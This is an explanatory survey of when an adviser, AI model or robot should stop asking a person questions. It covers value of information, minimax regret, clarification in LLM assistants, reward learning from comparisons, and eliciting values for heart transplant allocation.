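The best pair is A and C, even though flat B is the best single recommendation. A and C suit different tenants, and one of them is usually close to the best choice. "Do you prefer A or C?" is also the most valuable one-step question, at 0.1133. It is worth exactly as much as the best question about the weight w, so the adviser gains nothing by asking about imaginary flats. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that this holds in general when answers are error-free.

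A matching result has been proved for minimax regret. If a list leaves the smallest possible loss when the user picks from it, then asking the user to pick from that list is also the question that leaves the smallest minimax regret after its least helpful answer.

The theorem saves a lot of computing time. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), Viappiani and Boutilier report that finding the best question directly took two weeks for a catalogue of 506 options, while finding the best list took two days. Repeating the replacement step from the proof until the list stopped changing took 0.05 seconds. This shortcut can settle on a list that isn't the best, but in their simulations it usually led to the best product after a few questions. They also suggest letting users decide when to stop, since every list shown is already a good set of recommendations.

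Noise weakens the result by an amount that depends on the response model. If users pick each inferior option with the same small probability, however bad it is, the theorem still holds for lists of at most k options but not for lists of exactly k, because each extra option is another chance to make a mistake.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by γ, the best list is only close to being the best question. The expected loss from a mistaken choice between two options that differ in utility by z is

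z / (1 + e^(γz))

Large mistakes are rare and small ones do little harm, so this loss is never more than 0.279/γ. It reaches that level when the difference is 1.279/γ, at which point the user picks the worse option 22 percent of the time. If γ is 10, the user loses at most 0.028 on average.

The theorem concerns one-step questions, so it does not prevent stopping too soon. Suppose the tenant picks the better of two flats only 60 percent of the time. Their pick from A and C is then worth 0.563 on average, and every other pair is also worth less than the 0.60 from B alone. The best list of at most two flats is therefore just B, which leaves the tenant nothing to choose. Yet asking the tenant twice whether they prefer A or C would add 0.0041 on average, if their mistakes are independent.

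### Testing a bundle before stopping

An adviser who uses a one-step rule can guard against this failure with a simple test. Before stopping because every question has zero value, or costs more than it is worth, the adviser calculates the value of several questions together:

1. Compare the expected loss with the cost of one question. If the loss is smaller, stop.
2. Otherwise, calculate the value of two, four and eight answers to the same question, and of several different questions together.
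3. Subtract the cost of all the questions in each bundle. If any bundle is still worth asking, ask its first question, update the belief and start again.
4. If none is, stop.

With the 60 percent reliable tenant, the problem appears at the first step. Every answer about w = 0.5 has zero value, even though the expected loss is 0.1205 and there is plenty left to gain.

If a bundle has too many possible answers to list, the adviser can estimate its value by simulation. The adviser draws a utility function from the belief, simulates the person's answers, updates the belief and records the score of the best option. The estimate is the average score over many draws, minus the current best score.

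The bundles should include different questions as well as repeated ones. In Boutilier's example with the ring of outcomes, repeating an error-free question adds nothing, but asking about two neighbouring outcomes identifies the favourite pair half the time. Together, the two questions are worth 0.10 and cost 0.04.

If a bundle passes the test and the response model is right, the adviser has good reason to continue, since they can stop partway through and save the remaining cost. A bundle that fails is weaker evidence for stopping. If each answer about the flats costs 0.004, no batch of the same question is worth asking, because the highest value per answer is 0.00324. Yet an adviser who keeps asking until either yes leads by three or no is ahead still makes a net gain of 0.0004, though a gain that small would hardly justify a more elaborate calculation.

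A more serious risk is that the adviser overestimates how independent the answers are. If the tenant remembers the first answer and repeats it, two answers are worth no more than one, and in this example one answer is worth nothing. The adviser should therefore value a bundle only for the part of the error that repetition can remove.

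## Assistants that choose between asking and acting

People who ask an AI assistant to book a flight to London rarely mention their budget, when they want to leave or how they feel about layovers. The assistant can ask, or it can pick a flight and hope it suits them. The adviser had the same choice with the tenant, but the tenant's possible preferences formed a well-defined range of weights. For most requests, nobody has estimated how likely each possible preference is. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) get these estimates from a language model.

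### Estimating the value of a question

Their assistant starts with a list of things the person might want and goes through the same steps before each reply:

1. The model gives each item on the list a probability.
2. It writes a few questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no.
3. It predicts how the person would answer each question if they wanted each item. Combined with the probabilities from step 1, this shows how likely each answer is.
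4. It adds each possible answer to the conversation in turn and estimates the probabilities again.
5. The program calculates each question's value of information and subtracts a fixed cost. If the best question still has a positive value, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it acts.

This is a one-step rule, so it can stop too early. The fourth step can also give a question the wrong value, because a language model's estimates after each possible answer may not average out to its current belief, as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the model is 80 percent sure of one option now, and would be 90 percent sure of the same option whether the person said yes or no. The answer can't change the choice, but the program would value the question at a tenth of what a correct choice is worth.

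Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four settings. In a guessing game, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In a medical version based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it had to identify one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. In the third, it chose among three flights after seeing five earlier choices by the same traveller. In the fourth, it shopped online for someone who had asked for, say, a T-shirt without giving the colour, size or brand.

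Dong and colleagues compared the value rule with assistants that never asked, always asked the same number of questions, asked when the model judged that it wasn't ready to answer, or kept asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They tried several thresholds and numbers of questions, and used the best ones for the comparison.

A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes. In one diagnosis, an assistant with a 90 percent threshold stopped after nine questions and named the wrong disease. An assistant using the value-of-information rule kept asking because a correct diagnosis was worth so much, and it named the right disease after 13 questions. In one animal guessing game, the assistant using the value-of-information rule stopped after eight questions with the right answer, though it was only 55 percent confident, while the assistant with the threshold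 asked 17.

The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games combined.

| Cost per question | Best tuned rival | Rival's score | Value rule's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
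| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues describe the gain of 1.36 points as a result for high question costs, but the value rule did worse than its best rival at the two highest costs. At a cost of 0.20, the assistant would have done better to ask nothing. The model probably overestimated the value of its questions, because with accurate estimates the rule asks only questions whose average benefit covers their cost. The gain was also smaller in another set of results for the same model and games, where the value rule beat its best rival by only 0.26 points, again at a cost of 0.05.

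With GPT-4.1, the value rule did best on the flight task, where it asked an average of 1.5 questions and earned the same reward as a method that always asked four. It was less useful when the best strategy was simple. In the guessing games, when the penalty per question was only 0.01, a method with a fixed limit of 20 questions scored 14.40 and the value rule scored 14.14. In the shopping task, when the penalty was 0.05, asking nothing scored 0.54 and the value rule scored 0.52.

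### Acting first and accepting corrections

Dong and colleagues' assistant can act only once. But a person who gets the wrong answer can often say so and the assistant can try again, which makes acting another way to get information.

Suppose an assistant is 80 percent sure which of two films a person means. A correct answer is worth 1, and asking a question that would settle the matter subtracts 0.05. If the assistant's answer is final, answering immediately is worth 0.80 and asking first is worth 0.95. Now suppose the person can correct a wrong answer, and that having to read it and reply subtracts 0.15. Answering immediately is then worth 1 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.97, so the assistant should not ask.

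If the assistant is buying a cinema ticket and correcting a mistake costs 0.50, acting first is worth only 0.90, so the assistant should ask. In general, acting first is better if the probability of a mistake multiplied by the cost of correcting it is less than the cost of the question.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this comparison without a ready-made list of what the person might want. The model generates five interpretations of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then writes five possible questions and simulates an answer to each under every interpretation. It also simulates how the person would correct its best answer. The assistant asks a question only if asking is worth more than acting. Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit,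 after which the penalty rises to 1 at twice the limit.

They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. The table shows the results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Correctness runs from 0 to 1, and the word limits apply to the assistant's messages.

| Method | Questions, final answer | Correctness | Questions, correctable answer | Corrections | Correctness |
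|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Value rule, 100 words | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| Value rule, 400 words | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, 400 words | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Reason step by step, then decide | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |

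The value rule with the higher word limit asked fewer than half as many questions when the user could correct answers. In that setting, the rule that asked until it was fairly certain asked more than twice as many as the value rule, because it ignored the chance to be corrected. The value rule's main advantage was bothering the user less. Telling the model to reason before deciding gave slightly more correct answers when corrections were possible, but took about five questions and corrections per conversation instead of two to four.

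The gains were larger in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant plans meals for someone with unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. The value rule satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Part of the gain came from a better starting belief, because the assistant had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied about 50 percent, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but with an eleventh of the questions.

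An assistant can sometimes avoid choosing between asking and acting by answering every interpretation of a question. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions. Such answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length.

People do something similar. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people answered questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When they didn't know what kind of drink the customer wanted, they were more likely to list everything if the menu was short and to ask if it was long. The paper explains this with a model in which people become more likely to ask as the expected loss from acting immediately rises.

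Corrections help only if the person notices the mistake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people judge 89 of the conversations. The simulated user had rejected the final answer in 18 of them, but people would have accepted ten of those answers. Six of the ten looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. If the person in the film example notices only half of all mistakes, answering immediately is worth 0.885 instead of 0.97, so the assistant should ask after all.

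### Counting needless and missing questions

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an assistant asked the right questions, which a high score doesn't show. Its test set, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. A simulated operator knows facts missing from the request and the records, for example that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. The assistant can question the operator before it submits a plan. The plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if it can't be carried out.

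An optimisation program calculates the minimax regret of not knowing each missing fact. If one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, the regret is zero and there is no need to ask about it.

A fact can be important without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret is zero. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, and the regret is 0.093.

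The regret also depends on what else the assistant knows. In a task with two vehicles, the first vehicle's return time has a regret of 0.353 for an assistant that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of zero for the first assistant and 0.141 for the second.

Tang and colleagues also added decoys, which sound like the important facts but don't affect the best plan. In the same task, the second vehicle's return time is a decoy. An assistant that asked only useful questions would learn all the relevant facts and none of the decoys.

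| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Decoys learned | Loss of first plan | Loss if told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts. When it had to ask for them, it missed nearly half of the relevant ones, and 58 percent of its first plans were impossible to carry out. Asking more questions was not enough, since on 17 of the larger tasks it averaged 11.2 questions but asked about only 24 percent of the relevant facts, close to the share of decoys it asked about (21 percent).

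These models chose their own questions, so the results don't show how well a value-of-information rule would do. Tang and colleagues suggest testing an assistant that uses the optimisation program to rank its questions.

The models' losses fell to between 0.42 and 0.62 after up to two rejected plans. Real people may give less useful corrections than simulated ones. In 79 sessions with 19 people playing the operator, 43 percent of replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to fix it, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues therefore made the simulated operator in their main tests behave more like people.

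### How overconfidence stops the questions

Suppose again that a correct choice is worth 1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the choice is final. Asking a question subtracts 0.05, and the answer would reveal the correct choice. If the assistant's first choice is right with probability p, the answer raises the expected value of the choice by 1 − p, so the assistant should ask whenever p is below 95 percent.

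Now suppose the first choice is right 80 percent of the time, but the model says it is 97 percent sure.

| | Calculated by the assistant | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first choice is right | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Value of the question | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Value minus the cost of asking | −0.02 | +0.15 |

The assistant doesn't ask. Over 100 such requests, it avoids a total loss of 5 from asking questions but incurs a total loss of 20 from 20 wrong choices.

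Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence. If the first choice is right 99 percent of the time but the model's stated confidence is 80 percent, the assistant asks a needless question and loses 0.04. High stakes give some protection against overconfidence. If a correct choice is worth 10, the assistant asks whenever its stated confidence is below 99.5 percent, so it would ask at 97 percent but not at 99.9 percent.

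*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more consistent, cites evidence that these models are often systematically overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. Dong and colleagues found that stated probabilities matched results reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where mistakes are more serious.

A model's uncertainty can also be a poor guide to its mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces according to ambiguous instructions, and they asked questions more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out. But when a wrong placement was compared with a correct one, the beliefs were more spread out for the wrong one only 55 to 66 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent.

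A single confidence figure mixes different kinds of doubt. A shopping assistant may be unsure because the shop has many similar shirts or because the customer never mentioned a size, and asking the customer mainly helps with the missing size. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the model report its confidence in its next action separately from its doubts about the request. On simulated household tasks, half of which left out necessary details, this improved a combined measure of needless and missed questions by 36 percent over the better of two methods that used a single figure.

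Developers can also check a model's stated confidence against its results. If its choices are right only 80 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 97 percent, the program can use 80 percent in its calculation. This doesn't help when what the person wants is missing from the list of possibilities. The assistant then gives it a probability of zero, so it may not ask.

### The price of an interruption

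The rule also depends on the reward for a good result and the penalty for asking a question, both of which Dong and colleagues chose. A penalty of 0.05 per question was 5 percent of the reward for identifying an animal but only 0.5 percent of the reward for a correct diagnosis. Outside a game, someone has to decide how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than a wrong animal, which affects how many questions the assistant asks.

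Dong and colleagues acknowledge that applying the same penalty to every question is a simplification. A drawback of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' word limits is that an assistant can ask ten short questions without penalty, even though few people would enjoy answering them.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, give each question an effort score between 1 and 3. Every question starts at 1, with up to 1 point added if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is avoidable. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, but asking them to approve a replacement is not. A language model assigns the added points. When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this measure 75 percent of the time.

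Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models on customer service tasks. The table gives the average task reward and attention cost, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Rule adapted from Dong and colleagues | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |

The adapted rule earned less than unlimited questioning and took slightly more of the user's attention. But it scored questions by information gain, not by how much they would improve the result.

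A simple limit reduced attention use by 15.8 points, which was more than half, and lowered reward by 4.7 points. It therefore suits anyone who would give up more than 0.3 points of reward to save one point of attention. That rate differs between people, so Zhang and colleagues report reward and attention separately.

The downside of asking a question also depends on what else the person and the assistant could be doing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several assistants that work for one person and can search old records before asking, in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* Suppose the records have a 60 percent chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14 percent chance. At some point, asking becomes better than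 searching again.

Wang and colleagues assign separate penalties to notifying the person, the time they take to answer, and delays to the work. An assistant with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the answer may arrive while it is busy. But each question can also delay the answers that other assistants are waiting for. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each assistant separately is always optimal. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, and in simulations it reduced the total penalty by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

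## Stopping when the answers train a reward function

An assistant that books flights can list the available flights before it asks anything, but nobody can list every way a robot might move. A program instead has to search for the movement that scores highest on a reward function learned from a person's answers.

In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, like the tenant's utility for a flat. One driving simulation used in several studies has four features: the car's speed, its heading, and its distance from the centre of the lane and from other cars. A person compares short drives, and the program updates its belief about that person's weights.

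The program can reuse the weights on roads the person has never seen, so what it must learn before stopping is less obvious than it was with the flats. Some rules stop when the next answer would reveal too little about the weights. Others stop when another answer would no longer improve the robot's behaviour, or when the answers have identified one policy as the best.

### Stopping when an answer reveals too little

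Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the comparison with the highest information gain, which they write as a difference:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | weights)]

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits and is 1 for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is how unpredictable the person's answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be if the robot knew the person's weights, and it is high when the person can hardly tell the options apart.

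Suppose a robot needs to know how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed up to 10 metres per second is possible. Asking people to compare 4.9 with 5.1 would split the range in half, but they would answer almost at random. Both terms would be close to one bit, so the gain would be close to zero. An older method, volume removal, favours any question whose answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this method gives its highest score to a question that shows the same movement twice.

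They then give each question a cost, c(q), in the same units, and stop when no question covers its cost:

max [information gain(q) − c(q)] < 0

Their theorem states that this one-step test is optimal for a robot that maximizes information minus the total cost of the questions. Because answers overlap, several together never carry more information than the sum of what each would carry alone, so if no single question covers its cost, no set of questions can. The value of information lacks this property, since two answers from the tenant who is right 60 percent of the time are worth something although one is worth nothing. Measured in bits, that tenant's first answer already carries information, and each repetition adds less.

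This proof covers lists of questions fixed in advance, but a robot can choose its next question after hearing an answer. In Boutilier's ring of six outcomes, the person's two favourites are neighbours. Asking whether a particular outcome is a favourite yields 0.92 bits. Whatever the answer, a suitable second question splits the remaining possible pairs evenly and yields one bit. Suppose each question can cover only one outcome and costs 0.95 bits. An adviser following the test would ask nothing, although two questions would yield 1.92 bits and cost 1.90.

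The loss in this example is tiny, but it contradicts the theorem as stated. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) concede that information gain lacks the stronger property needed when questions depend on earlier answers. They drop the 2019 paper's guarantee about the choice of questions but keep the stopping theorem.

How soon the rule stops depends heavily on how noisy the answers are. If the tenant never makes mistakes, the adviser can always halve the remaining range of w and gain one bit, so a rule that requires less than one bit per question never stops. If the tenant instead follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by 10, the best question yields 0.54 bits when w could be anywhere from 0 to 1, 0.26 bits when half of that range is left, and 0.08 bits when a quarter is left. If the rule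 requires at least 0.1 bits per question, the adviser would stop when a little over a quarter of the range was left, regardless of which flats were available.

A cost in bits is also hard to set, because few people could say how many bits a minute of their time is worth. In 2020, Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 people with known weights on each of four tasks, and chose the cost that would end the questions once the estimated weights had stopped improving. On 100 new simulated people, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

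That result agrees with the theorem, but it doesn't show that the robot had learned to behave as people wanted by the time it stopped. The study with real participants couldn't test this either, because they all answered a fixed number of questions. They did find the questions easier than those chosen by volume removal.

Bıyık and colleagues also found that a single demonstration can replace many comparisons. On three simulated tasks, a program that started from one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as a program without one did from 20 to 35. But on a robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three demonstrations worked worse than one because they made the starting belief too narrow and centred it in the wrong place.

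### When knowing the weights is not enough

In the flats example, after the tenant's first yes, asking about 0.75 yields a full bit of information but has no value. Asking about 0.571 yields only 0.59 bits, because the answer will be yes six times out of seven, but it has all the remaining value, 0.0036. An adviser who maximises information gain asks about 0.75. If the adviser keeps halving the range, it takes two questions on average, including that one, to settle whether A or B is better, and the rule has no condition for stopping once this is settled.

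The best argument for learning the weights anyway is that they may be useful later. The tenant might move again in a year, when other flats are available, and a car meets new traffic every minute. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, used the driving simulation to test how well estimated weights work in new situations. They generated 40 sets of true weights and 200 estimates of each, and found the best drive for every estimate. They then moved the other car to five new starting positions and measured how much worse each estimate made the drive.

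The error in the weights predicted these results poorly, with a correlation of only 0.28. Estimates that were almost exactly right led to the best drive everywhere, but among less accurate estimates, similar errors in the weights could be harmless or serious. The error in behaviour in the original scene predicted these results much better, with a correlation of 0.92. One reason is that many different weights lead to the same best drive, so a program can have the wrong weights and still drive correctly.

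When Wilde and colleagues added more features, the correlations were 0.27 for the weights and 0.80 for the behaviour. In another task, a robot crossed a building where a user had marked 18 areas as good or bad for robot traffic. Neither the error in the weights nor the error in the behaviour predicted performance on a new route. Each weight in that task applies to a single area, so a robot that has learned the best way from one door to another may have learned nothing about the rest of the building. A rule that stops once the behaviour is right is therefore safe only for situations that depend on the same weights.

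### Stopping when the behaviour would stay the same

Wilde and colleagues choose questions by regret, much as the adviser did for the flats. Their program considers pairs of paths in which each path is the best under a different plausible set of weights. It shows the person the pair for which choosing the wrong path would be worst, after allowing for how probable the two sets of weights are.

In the building, this method found the best route in nearly all of 200 simulated trials after five questions. After eight questions chosen by information gain, the average path was still about 15 percent worse than the best one. The two methods estimated the weights equally badly. In the driving task with four features, they produced equally good drives, although information gain estimated the weights more accurately. The regret questions were also easier to answer because the two paths differed clearly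 in quality. Simulated people had a 94 percent chance of answering them correctly, compared with 84 percent for questions chosen by information gain.

Wilde and colleagues always asked ten questions. Their program could instead stop once the largest regret it finds is small, but this would not give the guarantee that minimax regret gives for a short list of flats, because the program searches only a sample of weights (200 in the driving tasks) and may miss the worst case.

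Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, compare whole policies instead of weights. They use the fact that a policy's expected total reward depends on how often it visits each state:

G(π) = Σ f_π(s) · r(s)

Here r(s) is the unknown reward in state s, and f_π(s) is how often policy π is expected to visit s. If two policies visit a state equally often, its reward cancels out of the difference between their expected total rewards, so there is no need to ask about it.

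In their example, a robot has four steps to collect food and doesn't know which foods the person likes. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends on how much the person likes the apple and the corn. The robot can decide after two questions, while a program designed to learn the reward for every food asks four.

For larger problems, the program proceeds as follows:

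1. Draw several reward functions from the current belief and find a good policy for each. These are the candidates.
2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that reveals most about this difference, and update the belief.

This avoids questions about states that don't matter, but it still measures information rather than value. Suppose the adviser applies it to flats A and B after the tenant's first yes. The difference between them is 0.7w − 0.4, so learning about the difference is the same as learning about w, and the program asks about 0.75 again. It could naturally stop when only one candidate is left. That happens if the tenant says that w is above 0.75, because every draw from the belief then makes A the best flat. Lindner and colleagues leave the stopping rule open and suggest either a fixed number of questions or a check for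 convergence.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, use the value of information itself, and they use it while the robot is working. They first train the robot on many versions of a task, so that it can estimate how good each action would be for each kind of user. At every step, the program calculates the value of asking which of two actions the person prefers. It asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise the robot acts on its current belief. (The formula printed in the paper takes the best action for each user before averaging over users. That gives every question a value of zero, so the averaging has to come first.)

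Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a slower one. An impatient passenger would want to overtake and a cautious one would want to slow down, so it is worth asking which the passenger prefers. On an empty road both passengers would want the same thing, so the car doesn't ask.

In a driving simulation, twenty-two people compared this method with two others. One asked when the car was very uncertain how good its best action was, and the other asked at random times.

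| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Immediate repeats of the same question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Rating for asking at important points (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Most of the questions in the uncertainty column were repeats. A rule based only on uncertainty can prompt more questions even after the best action for the car is clear, because it may still be uncertain how well things will turn out.

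Myers and colleagues set the threshold in simulation so that all three methods would ask about equally often. This makes the comparison fair, but the threshold doesn't reflect how burdensome a question was for these people, so it remains unclear how many questions a passenger would want. Their simplified calculation also ignores the chance to ask again later, which overstates the value of asking now when the question could wait. It also assumes that the car will know the person's preferences from the next step on, which makes acting now look better than it is. They suggest that these errors may partly cancel out, and the method worked well in their experiments.

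If the system waits until a question matters, the person may have to answer at once. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that this could be difficult in city traffic and suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead.

### Stopping when one policy is clearly the best

A developer may want to say with 95 percent confidence that a policy is the best one. *Pure Exploration with Structured Preference Feedback* (2021) gives a stopping rule for rewards that are weighted sums. The program keeps a set of weight vectors that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, and it stops when the same option is best under every vector in the set.

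Flat A is best whenever w is between 0.6 and 0.8, so the adviser can stop if 95 percent confident that w is in that range. If the range is instead 0.55 to 0.75, the adviser has to continue because B is better at the lower end, even though its advantage there is at most 0.015. Like FITradeoff, the rule does not account for how little a mistake would matter.

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, extend the idea to policies that make a series of decisions. Their program never fits a reward model. It starts with the last decision and compares the possible actions in each situation until one action's estimated chance of beating each of the others, minus a margin of error, is at least one half. It then moves to the previous decision, using the actions it has already chosen for the later steps. The final policy is the best one with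 probability at least 1 − δ.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so it takes many more comparisons to separate two actions that are close. Showing that one action is better takes about four times as many comparisons if it wins 60 percent of them as it does if it wins 70 percent, because 60 is half as far from 50. If two actions are exactly tied, the program never stops unless the developer specifies what difference is too small to matter.

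In this method, people compare batches of results rather than single ones, because the action with the higher average can lose most single comparisons. Suppose one action yields 10 a tenth of the time and 0.9 the rest of the time, while another always yields 1. The first averages 1.81 but loses 90 percent of single comparisons. It wins 52 percent of comparisons between batches of seven and 88 percent between batches of 20.

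The stated confidence depends on the assumption that people always pick the batch with the higher average reward. Few people could reliably do so after watching 20 clips of each action. Zhang, Wei and Ying say their method could use other models of how people respond if the gap between two actions were defined differently. But an error that everyone shares would still lead the program to the wrong policy with high stated confidence.

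In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), the limit on the number of questions also depends on the gap between the best action and the next best. The program requests a person's judgement of a pair only if its prediction of the answer is sufficiently uncertain. With d features and a gap of Δ, it requests at most about d²/Δ² judgements, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of features or halving the gap quadruples this limit.

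The more recent *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) starts from a fixed set of recorded comparisons and then collects more while the policy is running. It bounds how far the final policy falls short of the best one. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of new episodes, so halving it takes four times as many. The paper also gives a probability of finding the best policy once there are enough episodes.

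For many purposes, a good policy is enough. *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) lets the developer set a required level of reward. The program stops when it finds a policy that reaches this level or concludes that none does, and it limits the chance of a wrong conclusion to δ. It therefore doesn't keep sampling just to decide which of two good enough policies is better. But the program observes rewards directly, whereas comparisons show only which of two things is better. To use this rule with comparisons, someone would first have to define the required level, for instance by naming a policy that the new one has to beat.

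### Eliciting values for heart transplants

The most complete recent example of asking first and optimising afterwards comes from organ allocation in the United States, where more than 100,000 people are waiting for an organ. A scoring formula now ranks patients who need lungs, and officials are considering one for hearts. They set the weights in such formulas by asking people to compare patient characteristics, such as blood type and distance from the donor.

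In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that this confuses ends with means. They ask people which results they want from the whole system, and leave a program to work out which patient should get each heart. Each question shows two sets of results, each with six figures. For example, one option might add 0.7 years of life per donor heart and prevent 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but give 55 fewer transplants a year to people from disadvantaged communities. Participants can choose either option or say the choice is too close to call.

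The program models a person's utility as a weighted sum of the six figures and learns the weights in two phases. In the first phase, which lasts up to 30 questions, it keeps track of all the weights that fit the answers so far. It finds a point near the middle of this set and presents two options that would be equally good for someone with those weights. Each answer rules out part of the set. This usually works quickly, but progress can stall before the weights are precise enough.

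The second phase guarantees that the questions will end. The program creates millions of imaginary sets of results, represented as vectors scaled to the same length. A person's favourite is the one whose proportions best match their weights, so finding it also reveals the weights. In each round, the program takes a random sample and has the person rank it through pairwise comparisons. It then uses linear programs to discard every candidate that the ranking rules out as the favourite. On average, a round discards at least half of the candidates, and the answers from the first phase help it discard more.

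The program stops when the estimated weights, as a vector of length 1, are within a distance of 0.05 of the true weights, also a vector of length 1. The estimated utility of any set of results of length 1 is then within 0.05 of its true utility. This kind of rule, based on the weights, worked poorly for the flats, but Zilberstein and colleagues have a good reason to use it. They want weights that officials can reuse without repeating the interviews, because the available policies will change as medicine, donors and patients change.

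In simulations with error-free answers, the method needed fewer questions than either phase alone or a method based on minimax regret, and about as many as the best earlier algorithm. When Zilberstein and colleagues added random errors to the comparisons, their method's estimates were 30 percent more accurate than that algorithm's. But at the highest noise level, they report only that the error stayed below 0.35, which is seven times the 0.05 at which the program is supposed to stop. The guarantee assumes error-free answers, so with noisy ones the program can stop while the error is still above 0.05.

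Twenty-six members of academic communities completed the real interview, answering 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). The study excludes people who gave up, on average after 8.3 questions, so the results describe only people willing to finish.

Each participant then answered ten more questions, chosen at random, to test the learned weights. The weights predicted 75.8 percent of these answers, or 80 percent without those that were too close to call. The 80 percent rises to 93.6 percent if a prediction also counts as correct when it favored the wrong option by no more than 0.1 in utility, so most of the errors were between options that the weights rated nearly equal. The test can't show whether these errors occurred because people were inconsistent or because the weighted sum was slightly wrong.

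Zilberstein and colleagues looked for signs of a more complicated utility function by giving three language models the written explanations and earlier answers of 13 participants and having the models predict the ten test answers. The models predicted at most 79.2 percent of these answers correctly, while the weighted sum predicted 82.3 percent. This supports the simpler formula, but the test did not compare it with other mathematical forms.

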